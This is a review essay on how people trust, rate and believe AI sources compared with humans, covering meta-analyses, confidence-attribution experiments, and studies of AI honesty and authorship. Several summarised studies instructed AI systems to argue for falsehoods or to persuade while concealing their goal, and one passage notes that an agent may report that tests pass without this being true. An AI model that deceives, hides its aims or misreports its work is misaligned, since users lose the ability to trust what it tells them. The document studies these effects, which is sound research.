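| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

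The top left cell is the only positive one, as the theory predicts. The strongest aversion is in the bottom row, in the cell where AI seems incapable but nobody needs personal treatment. This is odd, because if each failed condition counted against AI, people should be most averse when both fail. A few extreme results partly explain this. With eight outliers excluded, the cell with the strongest aversion is −0.47 and the one beside it is −0.36.

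Qin and colleagues estimate that, even in the favorable cell, 80% of similar studies would have effects between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would still find aversion. Coders rather than participants made the ratings, so the analysis shows which kinds of situation go with appreciation, but it can't show that a participant preferred the AI because she thought it more capable.

Zehnle and colleagues (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analyzed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average preference for humans of 0.21 standard deviations. In their detailed results, published online, they expect the effect in a new study to fall between −1.20 (favoring humans) and 0.78 (favoring AI), so a new study could easily find strong aversion or strong appreciation.

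Their results support Qin and colleagues' first condition. Aversion averaged 0.53 in studies where the AI performed worse than the human, 0.23 where they performed equally well, and 0.11, which was not statistically significant, where the AI performed better. The results support the second condition more weakly. Aversion averaged 0.13 when the AI took account of what made a person unique and 0.24 when it did not, but this difference could be due to chance.

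The result depended heavily on which human the AI was compared with. People preferred experts to AI by 0.27 standard deviations, but preferred AI to non-experts by only 0.01. About four-fifths of the effects came from comparisons with experts, so the overall average of −0.21 mostly reflects how people feel about AI relative to experts. *In Praise of Computation* asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in various settings and found them about equally divided.

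Aversion also depended on the experiment's design. It was twice as large when each participant judged both the AI and the human as when each judged only one. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation when participants saw only one of the two. Similarly, in Longoni and colleagues' experiments with headlines, the AI penalty nearly doubled when people saw both labels.

The two meta-analyses have conflicting results for robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found by far the most aversion to robots. The second finding relies on only 13 effects, so it may reflect reactions to a few unpopular robots more than to robots in general.

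Algorithm aversion has declined over time. Zehnle and colleagues separate cognitive responses, such as judgments of competence, from feelings and behavior. Negative numbers mean people preferred humans.

| Response | Published 2015–2019 | Published 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Feelings | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behavior | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| All | −0.42 | −0.12 |

In the later studies, people judged AI about as competent as humans on average, but they still liked it less and were less willing to use it. Opinions may have changed as AI improved and became familiar, but the experiments also changed, and later ones may have studied tasks where AI would always have looked better. The estimated competence difference of 0.02 also has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, so a small penalty could remain. The drop of 0.07 standard deviations that Longoni and colleagues found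 for AI headlines is within that range.

### From choosing an adviser to believing a statement

Much of this research measures which adviser people choose or how far they follow its advice, and neither is the same as believing a statement. Choosing forces people to rank two sources even if they believe both. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. They could well have believed any single forecast from either one to the same degree, although someone who looked only at their bets would conclude that they distrusted the model.

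A different problem with weight on advice is that it depends on how attached people are to their first guess. People who believed 163 pounds was a good estimate might still have moved only partway toward it, because they also thought their own guess was reasonable. The difference between 0.45 and 0.30 is good evidence that the label mattered, since nothing else varied, but it doesn't show what share of people would have answered "true" if asked whether the man weighed about 163 pounds.

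Neither measure shows whether people distrust advice in general or can tell good advice from bad. Everyone who guessed the man's weight received nearly perfect advice, so trusting it more made their guesses more accurate. If the advice had been 200 pounds, the same extra trust would have made their guesses less accurate.

The two conditions in Qin and colleagues' theory suggest predictions about when people will believe an AI's statements. A reader doesn't need personal treatment to learn when the Suez Canal opened, so her belief in an AI's answer should depend mainly on whether she thinks AI knows more history than the human alternative. But she may doubt an AI's statement about her own symptoms, even if she thinks it knows more medicine than her doctor. These remain predictions, because only five of the roughly 80 articles that Qin and colleagues included are about news written by machines,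 and most of the others concern topics such as job interviews, medical decisions and self-driving cars. None of the articles appeared after 2022, so they hardly cover the chatbots that people use now.

The lesson that carries over most easily to studies of AI statements is that the choice of human comparison matters. A study that names a human source should make clear how much that person would know, and ideally include both an expert and a lay person.

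Seeing an AI make mistakes may also make people less likely to believe its later statements, but the forecasting experiments differ from chatbot use in two ways. Participants learned the right answer after every forecast, while someone who reads a chatbot's answer usually doesn't find out whether it was correct. The forecasting model's errors were also unavoidable, since nobody can predict a student's career exactly from an application. A chatbot that gives the wrong birthday makes a mistake that a reference book wouldn't, so a user who catches it might lose more confidence than those participants did. She might instead assume the question was hard and believe the next answer as readily as before. An experimenter could test this by showing people the same false statement attributed to an AI or a human, correcting it, and then measuring c and d′ on a new set of statements from the same source.

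## Why the same answer seems more confident from a machine

Colombatto and Fleming studied how confident people think a machine is in its own answers, whereas research on algorithm aversion and appreciation concerns how much confidence people have in the machine. In most of their seven experiments, preregistered between December 2022 and September 2024, people judged the same behavior as more confident when it was attributed to a machine. This could affect belief, because people often take a confident speaker to be well informed.

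### Watching a person and a robot

In the first experiment, 113 people looked at pairs of images resembling television static and decided which image in each pair contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers adjusted the pattern until each person was right about 60–75% of the time. Participants then watched a robot and another person do the same task, one after the other. They saw each pick and guessed, from 0 to 100, how confident the robot or person had been. Nobody told them whether a pick was correct, but they could see the images.

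Both agents were simulations with accuracy and speed based on earlier human participants, but the robot's picks scored an average of 54.2 for confidence and the person's scored 45.7. Correct picks scored about 10.7 points higher than incorrect ones, so calling the agent a robot raised confidence scores almost as much as being correct did.

At the end, participants also rated the robot as more trustworthy (d = 0.33) and more competent (d = 0.70). Here d is the average difference between a participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

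People otherwise judged confidence sensibly, rating quick picks as more confident than slow ones, and correct picks on easy pairs as more confident than correct picks on hard pairs. But they paid less attention to difficulty when they rated the robot. From the hardest pairs to the easiest, attributed confidence rose by about 8 points for the person and only 4 for the robot. The gap in attributed confidence between the robot and the person was therefore largest on the hardest pairs, where the robot made the most mistakes.

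The second and third experiments tested whether the result depended on human-like behavior or on the word "robot". In the second, a neural network determined both agents' accuracy, and both answered in about a quarter of a second. The third removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a "computer algorithm". The gap remained in both experiments, as the table of average attributed confidence shows.

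| Experiment | Participants | Task | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Find the pattern, human-like speed | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 109 | Find the pattern, machine-like speed | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 56 | Find the pattern, "computer algorithm" | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 59 | Choose the country with more (or fewer) people | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| 6 | 60 | Name the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

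### Facts, advice and emotions

The fourth experiment comes closest to testing factual statements. Participants watched an agent choose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Ten people had made all these choices earlier, and the researchers randomly attributed each one to "another participant" or "a computer algorithm". The algorithm's advantage was about 4 points, less than half its size in the visual task.

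This result is also less certain than the others. It was only just statistically significant (p = 0.036), and the analysis probably made it look stronger than it was. The analysis accounted for some participants giving higher ratings overall, but not for the label affecting some participants more than others. The final ratings of trustworthiness and competence were clearly higher for the algorithm, and they don't have this problem because each participant rated each agent once.

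The fifth experiment tested whether people would act on an algorithm's advice. Each of 52 participants picked an image, saw an adviser's pick and could then switch. The adviser disagreed with them 36% of the time, and they switched in about 30% of these cases. They switched more often when the advice came from the algorithm than from a person.

The algorithm's performance gave people no reason to switch more often for it. When two people disagree about which of two images has the pattern, one of them must be right, and if they are equally accurate, each will be right about half the time. Switching more often for the algorithm would therefore have made little difference to accuracy on average. The experiment didn't ask how confident the advisers seemed, so it can't show that people switched because the algorithm seemed more confident. They may have thought that computers are good at finding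 patterns.

In the sixth experiment, agents looked at photographs of faces and chose one of six emotions, such as fear or surprise. Here, the machine no longer seemed more confident, trustworthy or competent than the human.

Both groups gave a higher rating to whichever agent they watched second. People who watched the algorithm first gave it 68.9 and the person 73.2, while those who watched the person first gave the person 67.4 and the algorithm 71.0. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing humans make strange choices improved people's opinion of the algorithm, and some participants said that the human choices had surprised them. A simpler explanation is that ratings rose over time, as they did during each block of faces.

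### Changing what people believe about accuracy

People may expect a computer to be better than a person at finding patterns but not at reading emotions. If so, beliefs about accuracy could explain why the gap appeared in only one of the two tasks. The seventh experiment tested this by giving people different beliefs about two machines.

Participants watched 44 picks by "Algorithm A" and 44 by "Algorithm B" and learned after each one whether it was correct. One algorithm was right 54% of the time and the other 79%. The researchers then made both algorithms 65% accurate, stopped revealing which picks were correct and asked how confident each algorithm seemed. The previously better algorithm scored 58.9 and the other 55.1. Since the two now behaved alike and both were called algorithms, the earlier difference in accuracy must have made one seem more confident than the other.

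This is good evidence that beliefs about accuracy can raise attributed confidence, but weaker evidence that they explain the whole gap between machines and people. A difference of 25 percentage points in accuracy raised attributed confidence by less than 4 points, while the gap between the algorithm and the person in the third experiment was nearly 9 points. If the effect is proportional, participants in that experiment would have had to expect the algorithm to be almost 60 percentage points more accurate than the person to account for that gap, which isn't possible in a task where guessing gets you 50%.

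Perhaps watching 44 picks creates a weaker belief than years of hearing about computers. Colombatto and Fleming think people may also tend to see AI as confident, whatever they believe about its accuracy. That would help explain why people didn't rate humans as more confident in the emotion task, where they probably expected humans to do better.

Prior beliefs also explain why the gap in the visual task was largest at the start and shrank as people watched. Participants probably expected a lot of the robot and lowered their ratings as they spotted its errors, much as people lost confidence in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes. The drop was steepest among people who had just watched the person, perhaps because the comparison had raised their expectations of the robot. The gap remained at the end, after each agent had made 88 picks.

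Participants saw a running total of how far their guesses had been from the agent's actual confidence. But the total didn't show whether the guesses were too high or too low, so it probably isn't why the robot's ratings fell.

A chatbot user, who often can't tell when an answer is wrong, may keep her first impression of its confidence for longer.

### From confidence to belief

The confidence a reader attributes to a machine might lead her to believe its answer in two steps. She thinks machines are good at some task, so she assumes the machine is sure of its answer. She then takes its apparent confidence as further evidence that the answer is right. Colombatto and Fleming warn that this could become a loop in which she counts her belief about machines twice.

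Their experiments support the first step much better than the second. Participants who thought an agent was confident tended to find it trustworthy, but the correlations were modest (0.21 to 0.38). Some participants may have taken "How confident was it?" to mean "How likely was it to be right?" An experimenter would have to ask both questions about every answer to find out whether attributed confidence predicts trust beyond what expected accuracy predicts.

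Experiments that vary how confident an AI appears give better evidence for the second step. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report that people rejected even accurate recommendations when the AI showed low confidence, and found the AI more useful when it showed high confidence. *Adults more readily trust confident AI and humans*, a conference poster, reports that adults found confident sources more credible, whether human or AI. The effect was weaker for moral questions than for factual ones.

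But confidence doesn't always persuade people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly dismissed an AI's confident judgments that someone was lying. People who presume that others are honest may not change their minds just because a machine is confident.

AI advice can also make people more confident in themselves. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, those without access to the AI got 28% of the answers right, and their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100. Those with access got only 10% right, but their confidence was 75.9. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 17%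 to 1%. (These figures are for participants who earned nothing extra for being right.)

No group received the same wrong answers from a human, so the experiment can't show how much of this was because the source was an AI. Any plausible answer might make people feel that they know something. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that randomly giving people AI advice raised their confidence both in the AI and in themselves.

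If people did believe AI answers more because they seemed confident, and the boost were equal for right and wrong answers, people would be less suspicious but about as good at telling the two apart. But in the visual task, the machine's advantage in perceived confidence was largest on hard choices. If belief followed the same pattern, it would increase most on the questions the AI was most likely to get wrong, and people would be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

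Wording that shows when an answer is uncertain could counteract this. UC Irvine's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025) describes research by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers on two gaps. The "calibration gap" is the difference between what language models know and what people think they know, and it depends mostly on where people set their threshold for believing an answer. The "discrimination gap" concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers thinks explanations that convey the model's uncertainty can help with both.

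### Claims about chatbots

Some press reports have presented the experiments by Colombatto and Fleming as evidence about chatbots. Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) claims users rate answers from ChatGPT or Gemini as more credible than identical human answers, and attributes this partly to fluent, confident language. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes people overestimating the accuracy of "smooth-talking AI".

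But the agents in these experiments only picked images, countries and emotions, and participants never read a written answer or rated one for credibility. In an interview that HotHardware quotes, Colombatto said that people show confidence through their voice, face and posture, cues that AI systems often lack. That makes it more plausible that people rely on their beliefs about machines instead, but it is little evidence of what happens when a chatbot writes "I'm certain".

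Other research suggests that a chatbot's manner matters. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that users trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong. That effect came from how the chatbot wrote, not from an AI label on the same words. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that when researchers in Germany labeled a short nutrition text as AI-generated, people's ratings barely changed. Only about 42% of those who read the labeled text reported that it had mentioned a source, so many of them had probably missed the label.

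The original experiments also have limitations. The final samples ranged from 52 to 113 people, all from one online survey platform, and 77% of those in the first experiment were men. Everyone watched both kinds of agent, which tends to enlarge the measured differences between them, as it did with news headlines. The researchers preregistered the first five experiments within five months of ChatGPT's release, and people's ideas about what a "computer algorithm" can do have probably changed since then, though it's hard to say in which direction.

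### Why news labels have the opposite effect

In these experiments, the same answer seemed more confident when it came from a machine, but other research found that readers believe news slightly less when it has an AI label. The results differ partly because the researchers asked about confidence in one case and belief in the other. A reader can think that an AI reporter was completely sure of a headline and still think the headline is wrong.

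This can't be the whole answer, because people also rated the robot as more trustworthy than the person, while Longoni and colleagues, using similar measures, found that people trusted AI reporters less than human ones.

The most likely reason is that people made different assumptions about the machine and compared it with a different kind of person. Many people expect a computer to do well at a narrow task like finding a faint pattern, and the human alternative was an anonymous participant with no special skill. The AI reporters supposedly worked with little or no human supervision and were compared with professional journalists. Readers may doubt that a machine on its own can question a witness or notice that a source is unreliable. This fits the theory that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than the human. The emotion task, where the machine had no advantage, also fits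 this theory.

This explanation combines results from experiments that differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested it by measuring how confident readers think the source of a news headline is. If it is right, readers should be more likely to believe "Vietnam has more people than Turkey" when it is attributed to an algorithm instead of a stranger. They should be less likely to believe "The minister knew about the shortage in March" when it is attributed to an algorithm instead of a reporter, even if they think the algorithm was equally sure of both statements.

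## Whether people presume that an AI is honest

People can believe a machine's answer without considering whether the machine might be trying to mislead them. Research on credibility and confidence mostly measures how good people think machines are at a task, and provides much less evidence about whether people presume that machines are honest.

### Why honesty needs its own test

According to *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021), a person telling a typical lie says something false, believes it is false and intends to deceive. Falsity matters least of the three. In a classic experiment that Kneer describes, 70% of participants said a speaker was lying when she tried to deceive someone with a claim she thought was false but was actually true.

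Believing and intending both seem to require a mind. A reader who thinks chatbots have no beliefs or intentions may expect many mistakes from them but never suspect a lie. An article in The Conversation takes this view of ChatGPT, arguing that it can give false statements but can't lie, and concludes that we may sometimes rely on ChatGPT but shouldn't trust it.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, distinguish reliance from trust with the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbors used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. Trusting someone means treating them as a person who could betray you. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues conclude that honesty applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons, and they take no position on whether an AI could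 ever be one.

The opposing argument is that people attribute to a chatbot the motives of whoever builds and runs it. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the cheaper of two phones has an equally good camera, and it replies that the expensive one has won a photography award, she may well conclude that the chatbot is steering her, even if she doesn't doubt the award. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues discuss a similar case between people. A man asks his new girlfriend whether she has seen her ex this week, and she truthfully answers that her ex has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with her ex the night before.

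If people think machines have no intentions, an AI label should make them less likely to suspect a lie, whoever runs the system. If they project motives onto the AI, the label should have little effect on its own, and they should become suspicious when they learn who runs the AI and what that person or company wants.

### Whether people say that machines lie

Kneer tested how 333 Americans use the word "lie" with a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. For some participants Ken was an experienced employee, and for others he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says she isn't in the hotel. In one version his statement is false, and in the other it is true by accident because she has just gone out.

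The table shows how many participants said that Ken lied and that he intended to deceive the guest. The figures for intent follow from Kneer's regression results.

| | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Statement false: lied | 92% | 92% |
| Statement false: intended to deceive | 83% | 85% |
| Statement true by accident: lied | 75% | 64% |
| Statement true by accident: intended to deceive | 97% | 78% |

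Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human. The two differed significantly only in intent, and only when the statement was accidentally true. Ken's thoughts were the same in both versions, so it is hard to see why the figure for the human rose from 83% to 97%, and chance may explain part of that gap.

This is good evidence that people will apply the word "lie" to a robot. But participants read a story that named the robot and described what it knew and thought, so they didn't have to decide whether a robot can have beliefs. Someone who reads a false answer from a chatbot gets no such description. Kneer also asked directly whether Ken lied, which would bring lying to mind even for people who would never have considered it.

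In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero, Dula and colleagues gave each of 498 people one of three stories. In the first, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot that can't feel anything complains to a co-worker that it will be sore tomorrow.

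Only 55% of participants called the care robot's behavior deceptive, although it had told a plain lie, and another 22% weren't sure. The kind motive may have made people reluctant to call it deceptive, and on average they approved of what the robot did. There was no version about a human carer, so we can't tell how much of this reluctance was because the lie came from a robot.

The story about secret filming gives the best support for projection. When asked whether anyone else had been deceptive, 111 of the 161 people who read it named the owner or manager of the property, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the story about the care robot, nearly 80% named nobody else. People seem to attribute deception to someone behind the machine when that person has an obvious reason to deceive, at least when a researcher prompts them to consider it.

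When Rosero and colleagues asked participants how they would justify the robot's behavior, between 8% and 28%, depending on the story, mentioned its programming or said that robots can't deceive. We don't know how many participants believed that robots can't deceive, because the researchers counted these two answers together and some people may have held this belief without mentioning it.

Surveys about real chatbots can easily confuse dishonesty with error. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 220 people about deceptive answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. Participants mostly held developers and hosting platforms responsible, and users less so. But the study counted any false or misleading output as "deceptive", intentional or not. The most common kinds were oversimplified answers, which 54% of participants had encountered, and outdated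 ones, which 42% had. Few people would call an outdated answer a lie, so the survey measures who they blame for bad information more than whether they think ChatGPT is honest.

### When the AI argues for a falsehood

Another approach is to have an AI argue for something false and see whether people believe it. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing* (2022), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 explain why news headlines were true or false, and made it argue for the wrong answer in the deceptive explanations. They showed the explanations to 128 people, attributing them to either a "human fact-checker" or an "AI fact-checking system". The table shows how close people's ratings came to the right answer, where 100% is perfect.

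| | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 53.1% | 62.7% |
| After an honest explanation | 83.9% | 79.3% |
| After a deceptive explanation | 41.7% | 25.8% |

Average accuracy was 57.6% with the AI label and 56.1% with the human label, not a significant difference. However, average accuracy could easily miss a difference in belief. If people had believed the human more, they would have done better with honest explanations and worse with deceptive ones, and the two effects would have largely canceled out. Trust ratings are more informative here, and they were practically the same, at 3.72 for the AI and 3.74 for the human.

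In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 589 people, this time always naming an AI as the source. The AI's verdict of "true" or "false" misled people even without an explanation. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points on a five-point scale and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

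The researchers also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people's initial ratings left more room to move toward the wrong answer. Someone who rates a true headline 3.5 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move up by only 1.5 points but down by 2.5. If she always moves halfway toward the AI's verdict, she will move further when the AI is wrong, even though she finds the wrong explanation no more convincing.

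An earlier version of this research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also included trivia, but the labels in one of its examples are reversed. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone who believed that explanation was right. This error is a reason to give more weight to the results for headlines.

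None of these experiments shows whether people presumed that the AI was honest. Participants couldn't know that the researchers had made GPT-3 argue for the wrong side, and a deliberate falsehood looks like a mistake to someone who doesn't know the answer. Danry and colleagues asked six questions about trust, covering ability, benevolence and integrity, but analyzed the answers as a single score. Ability is close to accuracy and integrity is close to honesty, so reporting them separately would be an easy way to find out whether people think of a chatbot as honest but unreliable.

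People can learn to stop following an AI that always misleads them, provided they find out it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss five questions on topics such as physics and probability with a language model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they went on to trust the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, so they apparently couldn't tell which model they were talking to.

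The consent form had told participants that the study involved some deception. This warning might have made them suspicious, but it didn't help them work out that the model was misleading them.

In another of these experiments, people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, who wrote their own arguments, so people may have trusted the AI more because its arguments were better, not because they presumed it was more honest.

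Even the participants who got feedback may have decided that the model was bad at physics, rather than that it was lying. Each question had only two options, so participants who thought the model was incompetent should have ignored its advice, while those who thought it was deliberately misleading them should have picked the opposite answer. An experimenter could look for this difference or ask participants what they thought.

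### Telling which AI may be lying

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game in which players question two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive email, and then shut one down. Players don't have to decide whether to be suspicious, because they know that exactly one agent is allowed to deceive them, although it doesn't have to lie in every answer. In 415 completed games, they shut down the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time.

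Choosing between two agents is easier than judging one message alone, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 54% average accuracy in ordinary lie-detection experiments. Signal detection theory's measure of sensitivity, d′, allows a fairer comparison. For a choice between two, d′ is √2 × z(share correct), which gives about 0.24 here. The average from Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of lie detection between people corresponds to about 0.20. By this measure, people are about as bad at spotting a deceptive AI as a deceptive human.

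However, the deceptive agent did tend to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful replies, and a simple rule based on such features identified it 75.6% of the time, a d′ of nearly 1. Perhaps players were looking for contradictions in the story and paid little attention to how the agent replied. The same features may not identify other deceptive models, or this one with different instructions.

### An AI label compared with a disclosed motive

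The best evidence on what makes people suspicious of a chatbot comes from *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. In late July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults rate their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argued for the policy, and then rate their support again. They told the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them, and they told all participants that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

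The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the information around it varied:

- A control group saw no label.
- A second group saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout it.
- A third group saw the same label, and the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the AI label and no label was 0.06 points.

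An ordinary significance test can miss a real difference, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ran an equivalence test. They decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and the data ruled out anything larger (p = 0.002). Equivalence tests also ruled out a meaningful effect of the label on how warmly people felt toward the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

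Disclosing the instructions reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who saw the instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and argued back more in their heads. They also felt colder toward the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for the campaign, but were not significantly angrier.

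The researchers didn't ask whether the chatbot was honest. Their closest question was about manipulation, and people answered it differently when they learned what the chatbot was trying to do, but not when a label told them what it was. This fits Levine's truth-default theory, because the instructions supplied both a motive to deceive and a warning from a third party, and in that theory either can make a listener suspicious.

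In every group, 98–99% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. The experiment shows that the label adds little when people already know, but it can't show whether machine origin matters, because it doesn't reveal how they would have reacted to a human campaigner. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an earlier study that suggests machine origin matters little, in which dialogue persuaded people about equally whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human. A fuller test would vary both the supposed source and whether people learn its motive.

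It is also unclear which part of the disclosure worked. Every participant knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the chat, so a visible motive alone can't explain the whole effect. Maybe people didn't think about the campaign until the card spelled out its aim. Or they may have reacted to the order to conceal that aim, which is a much better reason to doubt a source's honesty than its having a side. Lawyers take sides too, and people don't usually call them dishonest for it. The researchers could test these explanations separately by telling some people only which position the chatbot would argue for.

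The experiment measured support for policies, not belief in particular statements, so it gives no estimate of c or d′. People who saw the instructions may have discounted good evidence along with bad. If most of the chatbot's facts were accurate, some of the reduction in persuasion made these people worse off.

### Suspicion that nobody prompted

These studies all asked people about truth, lying or their own opinions, or told them that someone might deceive them. To test the truth default itself, researchers would have to find out whether people question an AI's honesty unprompted. No published experiment seems to do this, although one may exist.

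Researchers could repeat David Clare's thought-listing experiments with messages labeled as coming from an AI or a human, and count doubts about honesty separately from doubts about accuracy. So few of Clare's unprompted participants mentioned truth or deception that an AI label could hardly reduce suspicion much. The label could increase suspicion, but most of the added doubts would probably be about accuracy rather than honesty.

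In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong, and tracked which websites they visited if they chose to check. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, and this depended more on their existing views of chatbots than on the answers. Those who never checked may have been in something like a truth default, or they may have wondered about an answer and decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. Either way, the study bears on whether people doubt a chatbot's accuracy, not whether they doubt its honesty.

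### Which systems deserve the presumption

Levine argues that it makes sense to believe other people because most of them rarely lie. No single rate of lying applies to AI, because language models can deceive when their training or instructions lead them to, as Candussio and colleagues point out. For example, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told the chatbot in their study to hide its goal, and it did.

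"Is AI honest?" is therefore a poor question. It matters much more which model it is and what its operator wants from it.

People also differ in how much they lie, but most are honest, so someone who talks to many people in a day will mostly hear from honest ones. If she instead asks one chatbot everything and it is dishonest, she has no honest majority to offset it.

Presuming honesty therefore makes sense in some uses and not in others. If a student asks a general-purpose chatbot when the Suez Canal opened, nobody has much to gain by deceiving her, so she only needs to worry about mistakes. If a campaign's chatbot tells her about a policy, she should assume it has picked facts that suit the campaign, even if each one is accurate. If an AI agent reports that it has finished her code and every test passes, she can run the tests herself instead of presuming the report is honest.

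## What makes readers suspicious of AI authorship

Someone who opens a chatbot knows a machine will write the answers. On a rental site or a social media feed, text usually appears under a person's name, and readers may not consider that an AI could have written it. Learning or suspecting that one did could act as one of Levine's triggers and end their passive belief. How strong this effect is depends a lot on how they find out and what else they are reading.

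### Readers mostly assume a human author

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people unlabeled posts. Each person rated one post that a human had written before 2020 and three that an AI had rewritten. The rewritten posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, practically no difference.

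The researchers asked only afterwards whether an AI had been involved. Participants answered "human" three times as often as "AI" for the human posts, and they were evenly split on the rewritten posts. Joos and colleagues call this near-chance detection because 49% of all answers were correct. But accuracy is misleading here because most of the posts were rewritten and people leaned toward answering "human". They suspected AI in 43% of the rewritten posts and 22% of the human ones. Excluding "don't know" answers, d′ was about 0.68, so they had some ability to tell the posts apart, but they needed a lot of evidence before answering "AI".

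People didn't seem to trust a post less for these signs of AI until someone raised the subject of AI authorship. They most often recognized posts as AI when the researchers had asked the AI to add a new idea. Earlier, the same people had rated these posts as more trustworthy than posts the AI had only refined.

Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analyzed 863 Amazon reviews that gave bestselling books one to three stars. About 4.4% suggested, unprompted, that an AI had written the book. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, but no more than 6% in any other category. Some reviewers may have had suspicions they didn't mention, and readers who liked the books were probably less suspicious.

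### The replicant effect

Readers who know that an AI wrote some of the texts they are reading have a reason to wonder about each one. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this with profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by real hosts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether each host would keep a clean home, care about their needs and not scam them.

In the first experiment, 389 people rated ten host profiles. Some believed the hosts had written all of them, and the rest believed an AI system had. Average trust was 66.64 in both groups.

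In the second experiment, the researchers told new participants that hosts had written some of the profiles and AI had written the others, but not which were which. The more strongly participants suspected that an AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. Because the researchers hadn't controlled which profiles participants suspected, they ran a third experiment with 208 people and 30 new profiles, which a separate group had picked out as especially human-like or AI-like. One group of participants thought hosts had written all the profiles, and three groups thought they were seeing a mixture. The table shows average trust; the figures for the mixed groups were calculated from the paper's regression.

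| What participants believed and saw | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| All written by hosts | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| Mixture, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Mixture, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| Mixture, guessed the author before rating trust | 69.4 | 66.2 |

AI-like profiles scored 1.8 points higher than human-like ones when people thought hosts had written all the profiles, but lower in every group that thought AI had written some of them. Their score relative to the human-like profiles fell by 3.1 points when the profiles had no labels, 4.4 when they were labeled and 5.0 when people had to guess the author first. The largest drop is about 0.3 standard deviations. Jakesch and colleagues call this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

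Lower trust in AI-like profiles accounted for only part of this change. Without labels, their average fell by 0.9 points, while the average for human-like profiles rose by 2.2. That rise could be due to chance, but seeing a mixture of the two may lead people to place more trust in hosts who seem human, as well as to doubt the others.

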